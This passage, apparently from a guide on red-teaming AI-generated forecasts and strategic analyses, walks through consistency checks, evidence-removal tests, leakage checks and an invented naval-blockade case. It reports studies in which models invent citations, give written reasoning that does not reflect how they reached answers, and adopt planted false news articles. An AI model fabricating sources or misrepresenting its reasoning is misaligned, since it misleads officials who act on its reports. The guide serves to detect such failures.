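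| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | March 40%, June 35%, fails |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | Needs a second wording |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% × 60% = 30%, so "talks and a ceasefire" should get 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%, passes |

The other five checks deal with combinations such as "A or B", and with longer chains of conditions.

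A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so the researchers needed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. They based theirs on the trader's guaranteed profit, in a market that pays by logarithms. Call the two June forecasts *p* for a ceasefire and *q* for none. The trader replaces them with a consistent pair, *r* and 1 − *r*, and the profit is

log(*r*/*p*) + log(*r*/(1 − *q*)) if there is a ceasefire, and

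log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) + log((1 − *r*)/*q*) if there is none.

The trader can guarantee the most by choosing the *r* that makes these two amounts equal. The guaranteed profit is then

*V* = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, *V* is about 0.01, and the researchers counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. The ceasefire pair, 35% and 72%, would pass with a *V* of about 0.006. The March and June pair would also pass, at about 0.003. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 8% and 99% add up to 107%, as the ceasefire pair does, but their *V* is 0.035.

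That tolerance is sensible for comparing models over thousands of questions, but too loose for a single forecast that a minister is about to read. The team can run a stricter test by asking each question ten times and averaging the answers. If the averages still add up to 107%, random variation is not the cause.

### How well consistency tracks accuracy

The consistency study covered eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers took questions from the two forecasting sites, and others that a model had written from news articles. They turned these into sets of logically related questions and put each question to the forecasting model separately. Most forecasters were tested on 5,000 sets. The outcomes of the original questions were known, so the researchers could check whether the forecasters with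 the worst contradictions also had the worst Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that contradictions matched inaccuracy perfectly, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
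| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second measure, based on statistical testing instead of betting, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. These may partly reflect general ability, since models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam, which involved no forecasting, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. On the betting measure, the ten checks together correlated only slightly more strongly than the exam did. The conditional check correlated much more strongly, which is a reason to ask about the peace talks as well as about the ceasefire and its opposite.

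Contradictions were also common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the opposites check on more than half the pairs.

These correlations come from comparing forecasters with one another. They suggest that a consistent model is more likely to be a good forecaster, but the ministry cannot use them to determine whether this model is right about this war.

Suppose the ministry's staff repair the forecast. They keep 35% for June, cut "no ceasefire" from 72% to 65% and lower March to 15%. Every check now passes. But if the true chance of a ceasefire is *t*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of

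*t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. If the true chance is 20%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.16. The coherent 35% forecast adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.1825. The trader's repair, which moves the June forecast to about 31%, would have reduced the penalty to 0.013, but only by luck. If the true chance had been 50%, the same repair would have raised the penalty from 0.0225 to about 0.035.

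Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions until no trader could profit from inconsistencies between them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the opposites, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. A contradiction is still worth finding, because it proves that at least one of the numbers is wrong. A red team should use it to decide what to ask next, rather than just adjust the numbers until they agree.

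### Reword the question and run it again

Before testing how rewording affects a forecast, the team needs to know how much the forecast varies between runs on the same input. Lu and Zhang ran one of their forecasting models twice on identical material, and the answers differed by an average of six percentage points. On 12% of the questions, the two answers fell on opposite sides of 50%. A five-point shift after changing one word would therefore not show that the word had an effect on that model, since the shift is smaller than the average difference between identical runs.

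Suppose the red team asks the ceasefire question ten times in the original wording and gets an average of 35%, with single answers typically about five points from the average. It then asks ten times whether "the two governments will halt hostilities" by the same date and under the same rule, and the average is 47%. The typical error is about 5/√10, or 1.6 points, in each average and about 2.2 points in the difference between them, so a 12-point gap is far too large to be chance. The change in wording is affecting the model's answers, and the ministry should not rely on either number until the team knows why.

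Some changes of wording should change the answer, though. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested models on simple everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced the new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the models changed their probabilities less when the fact was presented as hearsay, with differences of 2.0 to 8.9 points. A careful person might also give hearsay less weight, and the data can't be used to determine how much less, because they record only whether each new fact should raise or lower the probability. In several set-ups, the hearsay wording also made the models move their probabilities in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend.

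For the ceasefire forecast, the team can check the model's notes against the original news stories. If a story reads "a diplomat said a draft agreement exists" and the model's summary reads "a draft agreement exists", the summary has left out a reason for caution. The team can restore the attribution and ask for the forecast again.

The wording of a prompt affects a model's advice as well as its probabilities. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice (2026)* describes an experiment that kept the odds the same and changed only their description, from gains to losses. The recommendation changed in about 37% of matched repeats with fixed templates and 34% with more conversational prompts. In the conversational version, the rate ranged from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. If the ministry also wants a recommendation, the team should ask for it twice, once with the forecast worded as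 "a 35% chance of a ceasefire" and once as "a 65% chance that the war goes on".

### Take evidence away, or change it

Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find out which evidence the forecast depends on. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this by removing one news article at a time from the material for 354 questions. They used an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model, small by current standards, and averaged three answers for each version. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than five points. In 23% of those 460 cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have between two identical runs, so a reader would not have known from it that the article had affected the forecast.

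They also tested a larger model from the same family, making it answer without reasoning first. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as with reasoning, and on two-thirds of the main test questions it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning. Much of that model's written reasoning therefore came after its answer was already set.

The ceasefire model worked from eight articles, so the team makes eight new files, each with one article missing, and asks the model the question ten times with each. The model gives about 35% with seven of the files, and 22% with the file that leaves out a report saying the two sides have agreed on a draft text. So nearly all of the difference between the base rate and the forecast depends on that report. The team looks it up and finds that it quotes a single unnamed diplomat.

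Removing articles one by one can miss a claim that the forecast depends on. If two articles make the same claim, removing either one leaves the claim in place, and the forecast barely changes. The team should therefore also remove claims, along with every article that makes them.

The team can learn more by changing an article than by removing it. For example, a forecast that two countries will reach an agreement might rely on an article in which an unnamed diplomat says their talks are going well. If the team changes the article so that the diplomat says the talks collapsed, the probability of an agreement should fall. If the team instead replaces the diplomat with an anonymous social media account, the probability should fall somewhat. If the team only adds another newspaper's rewrite of the article, the probability should hardly move.

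Small models do badly on the last two of these. Lu and Zhang had a model write false news articles supporting a chosen answer and added them to the archive. Among forecasts that had favoured the opposite answer, one false article flipped 56% and ten flipped 89%. Five deliberately balanced articles also tipped 30% of forecasts upwards, so part of the effect did not come from falsehood, but the false articles had a much larger effect. After five invented reports, one forecaster raised its probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. Tether did not become insolvent. Forecasts rose by about 21 points whether the articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

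The balanced articles are useful to a red team because they show how much of a change in the forecast comes from the content and how much from simply having more to read. Lu and Zhang also tried making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. This almost cancelled the effect of one false article but worked much less well against five, which could outnumber the genuine ones.

Sarfati and colleagues found similar credulity when they inserted one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article and cited it openly on 81% of the questions, so a reader could at least have seen where the forecast came from. It mentioned the article and resisted it on only 15%. Genuine news can also mislead. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed (2025)* reports that recent articles sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and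 to the latest events. A report of a draft ceasefire from one unnamed diplomat could easily lead to both errors.

### Check whether the answer leaked

When a red team checks how well a model forecast earlier wars, the test is fair only if the model could not have known the outcomes, which is surprisingly hard to ensure. A forecast such as a 35% chance of a future ceasefire doesn't have this problem, because nobody can look up the outcome yet.

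Search engines can leak the answers to past forecasting questions even when results are restricted by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia et al., 2026) tested this on 393 settled questions, limiting Google results to pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%. One search returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Another returned an old article with a sidebar that linked to recent news. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. If a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentions no war, the model can infer that there wasn't one.

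On 93 questions from 2025, a model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about what it would get by forecasting 50% every time. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, its score improved to 0.11.

The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date only partly fixes this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that instruction on nine models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They compared questions settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs with questions settled after the latest. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned later events, but their forecasts were still more accurate than they would have been without knowledge of those events.

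The later questions might have been harder, which would explain part of that gap. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. But it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model's training data covered, so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from having the answers in its training data.

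The choice of questions can also leak the answers. In the *Pitfalls* paper, Paleka and colleagues compare testing on past events to being questioned by a visitor from 2035, who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already mark the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, "Will this war end before 2040?" can appear in a set of settled questions today only if the war has already ended. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one research dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

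The safest test uses questions that opened after the model's release, with saved copies of web pages as they stood at the time. The release date is a more reliable starting point than the official training cutoff. If the model came out last month, however, there may be no finished wars to test it on, and the ministry will have to settle for the model's record on questions that resolve sooner.

Even a clean record can mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hundred questions, half of them coin tosses and half about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and useless on the coin tosses scores 0.125 (lower is better). One who is useless on the rare events but moderately good on the coin tosses scores about 0.10. If the ministry mainly wants warning of rare disasters, choosing by score would give it the wrong forecaster. Leaderboard rankings can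 also mislead, because a model that bets everything on one big event, such as an election that affects dozens of questions, will sometimes come first through luck.

### Ask what would have to be true for the forecast to fail

The last test is to assume that the forecast is badly wrong and work backwards to the cause, as in a premortem for a plan. Asking for risks in general tends to produce a vague list, so a better question is what would have to be true for the right number to be 20%, or 60%, and which assumption would have to change.

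This is easy to calculate from the model's answers about peace talks. The red team varies one assumption at a time over a range it finds plausible and holds the other two constant.

| Assumption | Model's figure | Plausible range | Resulting chance of a ceasefire by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open by March | 50% | 20–80% | 20–50% |
| Ceasefire if talks open | 60% | 40–80% | 25–45% |
| Ceasefire if they don't | 10% | 5–15% | 32.5–37.5% |

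This is a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an input does. Here the first assumption matters most, and the team need not spend long on the third. If one government is offering talks only to gain time for an offensive, the chance that they open might be 20%, which would lower the chance of a ceasefire to 20% as well. The forecast passed the expected evidence check but could still be 15 points too high because of one misjudged motive. The ministry will also get an early warning by the end of March, when it will know whether talks have opened. The forecast should then move to about 60% if they have, or about 10% if they have not.

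Forecasts from large quantitative models also need adversarial review, and few of them get it. In the April 2026 RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call for regular adversarial review of models that predict when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work as well as humans can. One influential example is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Its forecast depends on how much computing power such an AI would need, how fast algorithms improve and how much money people will spend. Some models also need an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and published estimates differ by factors of ten or more. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody outside the original teams has systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions.

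They want independent teams to replicate these models and run sensitivity analyses on the main inputs. They also want rival models with a different structure, a shared record of each model's assumptions, and red teams that construct scenarios in which the leading forecasts fail. They cite little evidence for red teaming, since one of their two sources is the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*, which teaches the techniques but does not measure their results. The case for sensitivity analysis is easier to make, because definitions alone can move these forecasts by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

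Replication means having someone else redo the work from a description of it to see whether they get the same answer. It can expose coding mistakes and choices the original team didn't write down. To replicate the ceasefire forecast, the ministry would give a second team only the question, the rule and the date, and let it find its own evidence. Asking the model the same question again wouldn't be enough, because the second run would start from the same file and probably rely on the same diplomat. If the second team arrives at 18%, that wouldn't prove either number right, but the two teams could compare their assumptions line by line to find the source of the 17-point difference.

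## How to test an AI-supported strategic analysis

Few strategic analyses give a probability that anyone can later score. A paper may conclude that a rival is preparing for war, or that sanctions will fail, and support this with several pages of argument. The red team therefore has to test the argument, including what it leaves out.

In an invented example, a rival state has moved eleven patrol ships to a base near a country's main port, and the two states already disagree about their sea border. An official asks an AI model for an assessment and gets two pages with these conclusions:

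- The rival will blockade the port by the end of November.
- The blockade will last at least a month and force the government to give way over the border.
- The government should send two frigates to the area now.

The model cites a satellite company's images of the ships, and a notice from the rival's coast guard that closes one of the port's two shipping channels for six weeks. It also cites a research institute's report, which quotes one of the rival's admirals as saying the leadership has approved a blockade. It adds, without a citation, that the port handles 70% of the country's fuel imports. The only other explanation it gives is a naval exercise, which it rejects because of the admiral's statement.

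The paper reads well and contains nothing absurd, but it cites a report that the institute never published, relies on four unstated assumptions, and omits a plausible explanation for the ships.

### List the key judgments and map the argument

The team begins by writing out the key judgments separately, because the evidence for one may be much better than the evidence for another. The three bullet points contain four judgments, since a blockade could last a month without forcing anyone to give way, which makes its length and its effect separate judgments.

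In its handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence then recommends argument mapping. The team writes each conclusion on a slip of paper and works backwards, adding a slip for every fact, assumption and deduction that supports it and connecting them with arrows. The Ministry calls slips that link to nothing "orphans". In a model's paper, an orphan might be a paragraph on the rival's defence budget. Orphans are worth marking because they can make the paper look better researched without supporting any conclusion.

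The ships and the closed channel on the blockade paper's map could indicate either a blockade or an exercise. Only the admiral's statement makes a blockade more likely than an exercise, so the team checks that statement first.

### Open every source

The British handbook has a "quality of information check" for sources. The team lists all the sources and compares each quotation with the original. It then considers who published each source and whether they were biased, whether the sources are all of one type, and whether the analysis kept the caveats on ambiguous information. The seven steps don't include confirming that each source exists, presumably because human analysts seldom invent one. A red team should add that step when it checks a paper written by a model.

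*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a simple way to check whether a model invented a web address it cited. If the address leads nowhere, the red team looks it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means the page was real, and the team can read it. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address, although the archive does not hold every page. Among ten commercial models and research agents from 2024 and 2025, between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses were dead and had no archived copy.

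When three newer models could check web addresses while writing, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checking tool but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

In the blockade example, the link to the institute's report is dead and the archive has no copy. The institute's list of publications does not include it, and a search for the admiral's words finds nothing. The team removes the admiral's statement. The team should not ask the model for a better citation, because the model might find a real page on the same subject and attach it to an invented quotation.

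An AI-supported analysis can cite a real, relevant page that doesn't support its claim, so checking that the page exists isn't enough. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) had 14 models write cited answers to research questions. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were about the right subject. But the page supported the specific claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model.

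These figures may be a little harsh. Another model made the rulings, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of them, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Newer models may also do better.

More searching made the citations less reliable. As researchers raised the number of times a model could use its search and reading tools from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the linked pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked. A long list of working, relevant links is therefore weak evidence for the claims, and someone has to open the pages and find the sentence that supports each one.

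A source can support a claim and still be false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 5,933 credible but misleading documents and tested whether research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, would adopt the false conclusions. Models that checked the documents consistently classified them as misleading, but the agents could still endorse their claims. Defences applied before and after the research reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. This is a reason to read the most important sources separately from the analysis that uses them.

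### Separate the evidence from the model's memory

US intelligence standards require analysts to keep information apart from assumptions and judgments. To meet them, according to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), an AI tool would need to cite its source documents, mark any wording it took from them, and avoid characterising facts unless asked to. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If the tool reports only that the suspect drove "evasively", it has replaced an observation with an interpretation, and the reader can no longer consider other explanations, such as bad driving.

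McMahon suggests prompting the tool to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgments. That helps, but the same model generates the labels. A better check is to look for each of the paper's claims in the documents the model retrieved. If a claim isn't in any of them, it probably came from the model's training. It may still be right, but it has no source or date.

The 70% figure for fuel imports is not in any source the model retrieved. The team looks up the official statistics and finds that the figure was correct three years ago. A pipeline has opened since, and the port's share is now 45%. The team also sees that the model described the ships as "massing", while the satellite images show eleven ships tied up at a base.

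### Write down the assumptions and rank them

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, words such as "typically" and "generally" often indicate an unstated assumption. With a model's paper, it is probably more reliable to go through the argument map and ask, at each arrow, what would have to be true for the step to follow. In the blockade paper, this turns up four assumptions:

- **Purpose:** the ships came because of the port.
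- **Foreign navies:** the rival's leaders expect other countries' navies to stay out.
- **Supplies:** the ships can keep up a blockade for a month.
- **Fuel:** losing the port would hurt enough to make the government give way.

It is not unusual for a whole strategy to rest on as few as four assumptions. A former member of US Central Command's red team writes in War on the Rocks that the command's plans for Afghanistan and Syria in 2013 rested on two core assumptions, one about the Afghan security forces.

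A US Army handbook recommends choosing which assumption to examine first by numbering the assumptions, drawing a line between any two where one influences or depends on the other, and starting with the one that has the most lines. This is quick, but it ignores how important each connection is. The handbook warns of the same problem in a related technique, where an effect with only one arrow could still be something as important as a civil war. A better test is to remove each assumption in turn and see which key judgments still hold.

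The team also needs a way to record how good the evidence for each assumption is. The British handbook has three grades: supported, caveated and unsupported. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes six:

- **Documented:** current, traceable evidence supports the assumption.
- **Tested:** a pilot, simulation, audit or independent review supports it.
- **Inferred:** it comes from similar cases or expert judgment.
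- **Asserted:** someone stated it without enough evidence.
- **Contradicted:** there is evidence against it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence is unavailable, or someone has withheld it.

Janssen designed the scale for company boards that are deciding whether to adopt AI, so it covers plans to use AI, not papers that AI wrote. It still works well for such papers because a model writes assertions and documented facts in the same confident tone. "Purpose" looked documented before the source check because the admiral had apparently confirmed it, but without that confirmation it is only asserted.

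Janssen also wants a falsification condition for every assumption, meaning something observable that would show it to be false. The team's list now looks like this:

| Assumption | What the paper loses without it | Grade | Team's confidence | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everything | Asserted | 60% | The ships start patrolling somewhere else |
| Foreign navies | Most of the case for a blockade | Asserted | 70% | The rival's leaders warn their own side to expect intervention |
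| Supplies | The month's duration, and the pressure that depends on it | Unknown | 50% | No more supply ships arrive by 1 November |
| Fuel | The prediction that the government gives way | Inferred | 50% | Reserves and the pipeline could cover several months |

The confidence figures come from a technique in the US Army's handbook. Each team member anonymously writes down a percentage for each assumption, and the team averages the answers for each assumption and multiplies the averages together. In the handbook's example, six assumptions with confidences of 75% to 93% give 36%. This is the chance that all six are right, though one line of the handbook mistakenly describes it as the chance that at least one is wrong, which is 64%.

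For the blockade paper, the chance that the model's whole story is right is roughly 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10%, if it needs all four assumptions and they are independent. But "purpose" and "supplies" could easily be correlated, since a rival that has planned a blockade has probably arranged supplies for it too.

If the four are not independent, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 50%, which is the confidence in the weakest of them. The model wrote that the full story "will" happen, even though it is at best as likely as not.

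### Have a second group answer without seeing the conclusion

The next step is to give the question to people who don't know what the model concluded. The UK Ministry of Defence's advice on red cells, the groups that play an adversary, comes closest to this. It recommends keeping them apart from the planners, in a separate location if possible, so that they don't learn their own side's intentions. In the US Army's "Team A / Team B" exercise, by contrast, each team receives a known position and builds the best case for it. This works well for comparing two existing views but is poorly suited to finding new ones.

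The team asks "What will the eleven patrol ships do between now and the end of November?" instead of a leading question such as "Will the rival blockade the port?"

The group first lists possible explanations without any documents, then examines the satellite images and the coast guard's notice. These are the same documents the model had, so comparing the two analyses shows whether the model reasoned well from them. The group then searches for its own documents to check whether the model missed any.

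One member of the group, who used to work in offshore drilling, suggests the hypothesis the paper omits, that the ships have come to escort a rig. A six-week closure of one channel would keep other traffic away while the rig arrives and sets up. A search then finds that the rival's energy ministry has hired a rig for the disputed waters.

The team can now compare all three explanations using analysis of competing hypotheses, which both handbooks teach. The team marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. In the US Army's version, consistent evidence scores 0, and inconsistent evidence scores −1 multiplied by its credibility and its relevance, each rated from 0 to 2. The team scores the hypotheses with the invented report and then without it to see how much the report distorted the result.

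| Evidence | Blockade | Exercise | Rig escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven patrol ships at the base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one of two channels closed | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel closed for six weeks | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Only one supply ship in the images | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The admiral's statement | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| **Total with the statement** | **−4** | **−6** | **−4** |
| **Total without it** | **−4** | **−2** | **0** |

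The six-week closure counts against an exercise because the rival's exercises usually last less than a week. A blockade scores better than an exercise, the only alternative the model considered, but only if the admiral's statement is included. Without it, a blockade scores worst of the three hypotheses. The ships are the most striking evidence in the paper, but they don't help to choose between the hypotheses because they fit all of them.

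The weights are rough guesses. A score of zero means only that the group has found no evidence yet against the hypothesis that the ships are escorting a rig, partly because nobody has been looking for any.

### Argue from the rival's position

A red cell takes the rival's side. The UK Ministry of Defence advises the cell to consider the adversary's circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, and to include people who know the country well. The main danger is mirroring, or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. In 1941, American officials knew that Japan's leaders considered an attack on the United States very risky, and concluded that Japan would not attack. Japan's leaders weighed the risk differently and attacked Pearl Harbor.

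The cell tries to write the blockade order that the rival's naval staff would need. It finds that the blockade would require more supply ships than the one shown in the images. The rival's own grain exports also pass through the same port, so a blockade would raise its shipping costs and annoy its customers. Both points weaken the paper's case. On the other hand, the rival's leader faces a difficult party congress in November and might accept this damage to its trade for a quick victory. The cell includes this point because looking only for reasons against the paper would also be a bias.

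The cell also considers the recommendation to send frigates. Two frigates arriving while a rig is under tow would look to the rival like an attempt to stop the drilling. The rival might respond by sending warships and closing the other channel, in which case the government would have helped cause the blockade it was trying to prevent.

A US Army handbook describes a technique for tracing the effects of a plan. For each task, the team lists the assumptions and dependencies, then the immediate result, how people will feel about it, and what they will think as a result. The handbook's example is disarming the population in Somalia. People hand over their weapons and feel unable to protect themselves, then blame the coalition when crime rises.

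### Rerun the model and inspect the record

Both handbooks assume human authors. Many of the British techniques counter deference, group pressure and optimism. For instance, the rule "everyone speaks once before someone speaks twice, seniors speak last" does not help with a paper by a single model, though it is still useful in the red team's own meetings. Source checks, argument maps and competing hypotheses work whether a person or a model wrote the text.

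The biggest change is in how far testers can rely on the author's explanation, since a model's stated reasoning is as poor a guide to how it reached its answer here as it is with forecasts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when models trained to reason step by step relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning.

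The argument map shows the argument written in the paper, which may not be how the model reached its conclusion. The written argument is still worth testing because the government will act on it. But the team should also find out why the model reached its conclusion, because the same cause may affect the next paper.

A red team can test whether the reasoning a model gives affects its answer by changing part of that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a claim in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the claim was irrelevant to it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a similar test, which is to change the factor cited as decisive in the model's answer and run the model again.

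Suppose the model's output lists the movement of the ships as the decisive evidence for a blockade. The team edits the documents so that the ships have left the base, then runs the model ten times. The model still predicts a blockade in nine of the ten runs, so the movement of the ships was not decisive.

The team then reads the saved prompt, "Assess the rival's plans to blockade the port," in which the official assumed that the rival had such plans. When the team restores the ships and asks the neutral question instead, the model predicts a blockade in three runs out of ten and mentions drilling in two. The original prompt explains the conclusion and the missing hypothesis better than anything in the two pages.

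Rerunning the analysis can expose invented sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force unit, notes that a model may fabricate its sources. If a cited report appears in only one of ten runs, it deserves suspicion. But a source or conclusion that appears in all ten may still be wrong, because the same model can repeat a mistake.

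These tests depend on a record of how the analysis was produced. It should include the prompt and any standing instructions, the name and version of the model, its searches, copies of the pages it retrieved, and any changes people made afterwards. Without the searches and pages, the team can't tell which claims came from retrieved sources and which came from the model's training. Nobody would have discovered that the official's question assumed a blockade if the prompt hadn't been kept. If the record is missing, the team should report this as a finding, as Janssen does with unavailable evidence.

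### Write findings that someone can act on

A red team should report how serious each problem is and what evidence would settle it. In the table below, a critical finding means the government should not act on the paper until someone resolves the problem. A serious finding means a judgment may still hold, but with a lower probability or a different scale.

| Finding | Step that found it | Severity | What would settle it |
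|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's report does not exist | Opening the sources | Critical | A copy from the institute itself |
| The paper omits a rig escort | Blind re-analysis | Critical | The rig's position over the next ten days |
| No evidence links the ships to the port | Mapping the argument | Critical | The ships' patrol routes |
| The rival may expect foreign navies to intervene | Mapping the argument, then the red cell | Serious | Its diplomatic contacts with those countries |
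| The ships may lack supplies for a month | Mapping the argument, then the red cell | Serious | The arrival of more supply ships |
| The port matters less for fuel than the model wrote | Checking claims from memory, then mapping the argument | Serious | Current reserves and pipeline capacity |

The findings give the government a good reason to wait for news of the rig before sending the frigates, although they do not rule out a blockade.

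The UK Ministry of Defence advises red teams to be fair, constructive and impersonal without avoiding hard truths. An official who asked the model a loaded question may want to tone down the report to protect their reputation. Janssen's independence rules are meant to prevent this. The strategy's owner can't supervise the red team or narrow its scope. Managers may correct factual errors but may not "delete, soften, or rewrite" findings, and their response goes in a separate document. The team reports any refusal to give it access to information, and it must have no financial interest in the strategy going ahead.

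For an AI-written paper, these rules should cover the official who commissioned it and whoever built or runs the AI system. Janssen also counts a review as compromised if the same party both argues for the strategy and challenges it. Whether a model can review its own paper therefore depends on its independence as well as its ability.

Nobody has yet shown that this framework leads to better decisions. Janssen is open about the lack of empirical validation and proposes four ways to get some:

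- applying the framework to past AI projects that failed, to see whether it would have exposed the weak assumptions
- running exercises in which boards review a strategy with and without the red team's material
- having independent reviewers grade the same assumptions, to see whether they agree
- trying it on a real decision.

The grading test would take little effort and should probably come first. If two competent reviewers can't agree on whether an assumption is "inferred" or "asserted", the grades add little to an ordinary written comment. Janssen also warns against reading the grades as probabilities. An assumption can turn out to be right or wrong whether it is graded "documented" or "asserted".

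### Scenarios and AI-run wargames

Models can also write crisis scenarios and play the countries in a wargame. The results often look like evidence, especially when they come with numbers, so red teams need to challenge them too.

Johnson (2026), in the *European Journal of International Security*, uses the term "synthetic foresight" for the use of generative AI to simulate an adversary's intentions and possible futures. Johnson identifies three risks of using it in nuclear crises. Leaders may come to see unlikely paths to escalation as normal. They may attribute intentions to an adversary with a certainty that comes only from the software. And they may act on a simulated future in ways that help bring it about, as the frigates could in the blockade example. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often these things happen.

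A red team can challenge AI-written scenarios by reversing a method for writing them. In the "cone of plausibility" taught by the UK Ministry of Defence, analysts choose four to six drivers, such as oil exports or the progress of peace talks. They write one sentence on how each driver will develop and another on its impact, then combine the impacts into a story. The red team starts with the finished scenarios, extracts the drivers, and looks for assumptions that are the same in every scenario. For example, if a model writes five scenarios about the port and all five assume the ships have come to threaten it, the government has seen only one explanation for the ships' arrival.

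Researchers can repeat or alter each other's wargames at low cost when the players are AI agents, which is rarely true of wargames with human players. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), AI agents played strategic games while researchers recorded their private reasoning and public messages. The agents followed recognisable strategic logics, and their behaviour changed with the conditions largely as theory predicts. But the paper stresses that the agents are not state leaders, bureaucracies or publics.

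*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) sensibly distinguishes training from prediction. Language models are good at playing the believable, responsive opponents that a training game needs, but a prediction has to match the real world. The designers of a rule-based simulation can specify and check its possible outcomes, whereas an AI agent may make up a plausible fact mid-game.

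Suppose the government runs an AI wargame of the port crisis 100 times, and the rival imposes a blockade in 62 of them. The usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and a thousand runs would shrink it to about three. But that margin covers only random variation between runs. Every run uses the same model, briefing and rules, so more runs will not correct a mistake in any of them. The 62% describes how this game behaves, not the probability of a real blockade.

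The red team looks for mistakes by changing one part of the game at a time, and could start with the physical details. *IFPV* (2026), which presents a system for generating military plans and testing them in a detailed simulation, criticises many AI wargames for concentrating on narrative and strategic reasoning while neglecting physical execution and how weapons engage. It adds that some studies use language models as players or judges without tying them closely to a detailed simulation or numerical measures. In the port game, the red team finds that the ships have no fuel limit. When it adds one, blockades occur in 35 runs instead of 62.

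The list of permitted moves also affects the result. The rival could only blockade, attack, negotiate or withdraw, so the game left out the rig, as the paper had. When the team added escorting a rig as a fifth move, blockades fell to 12.

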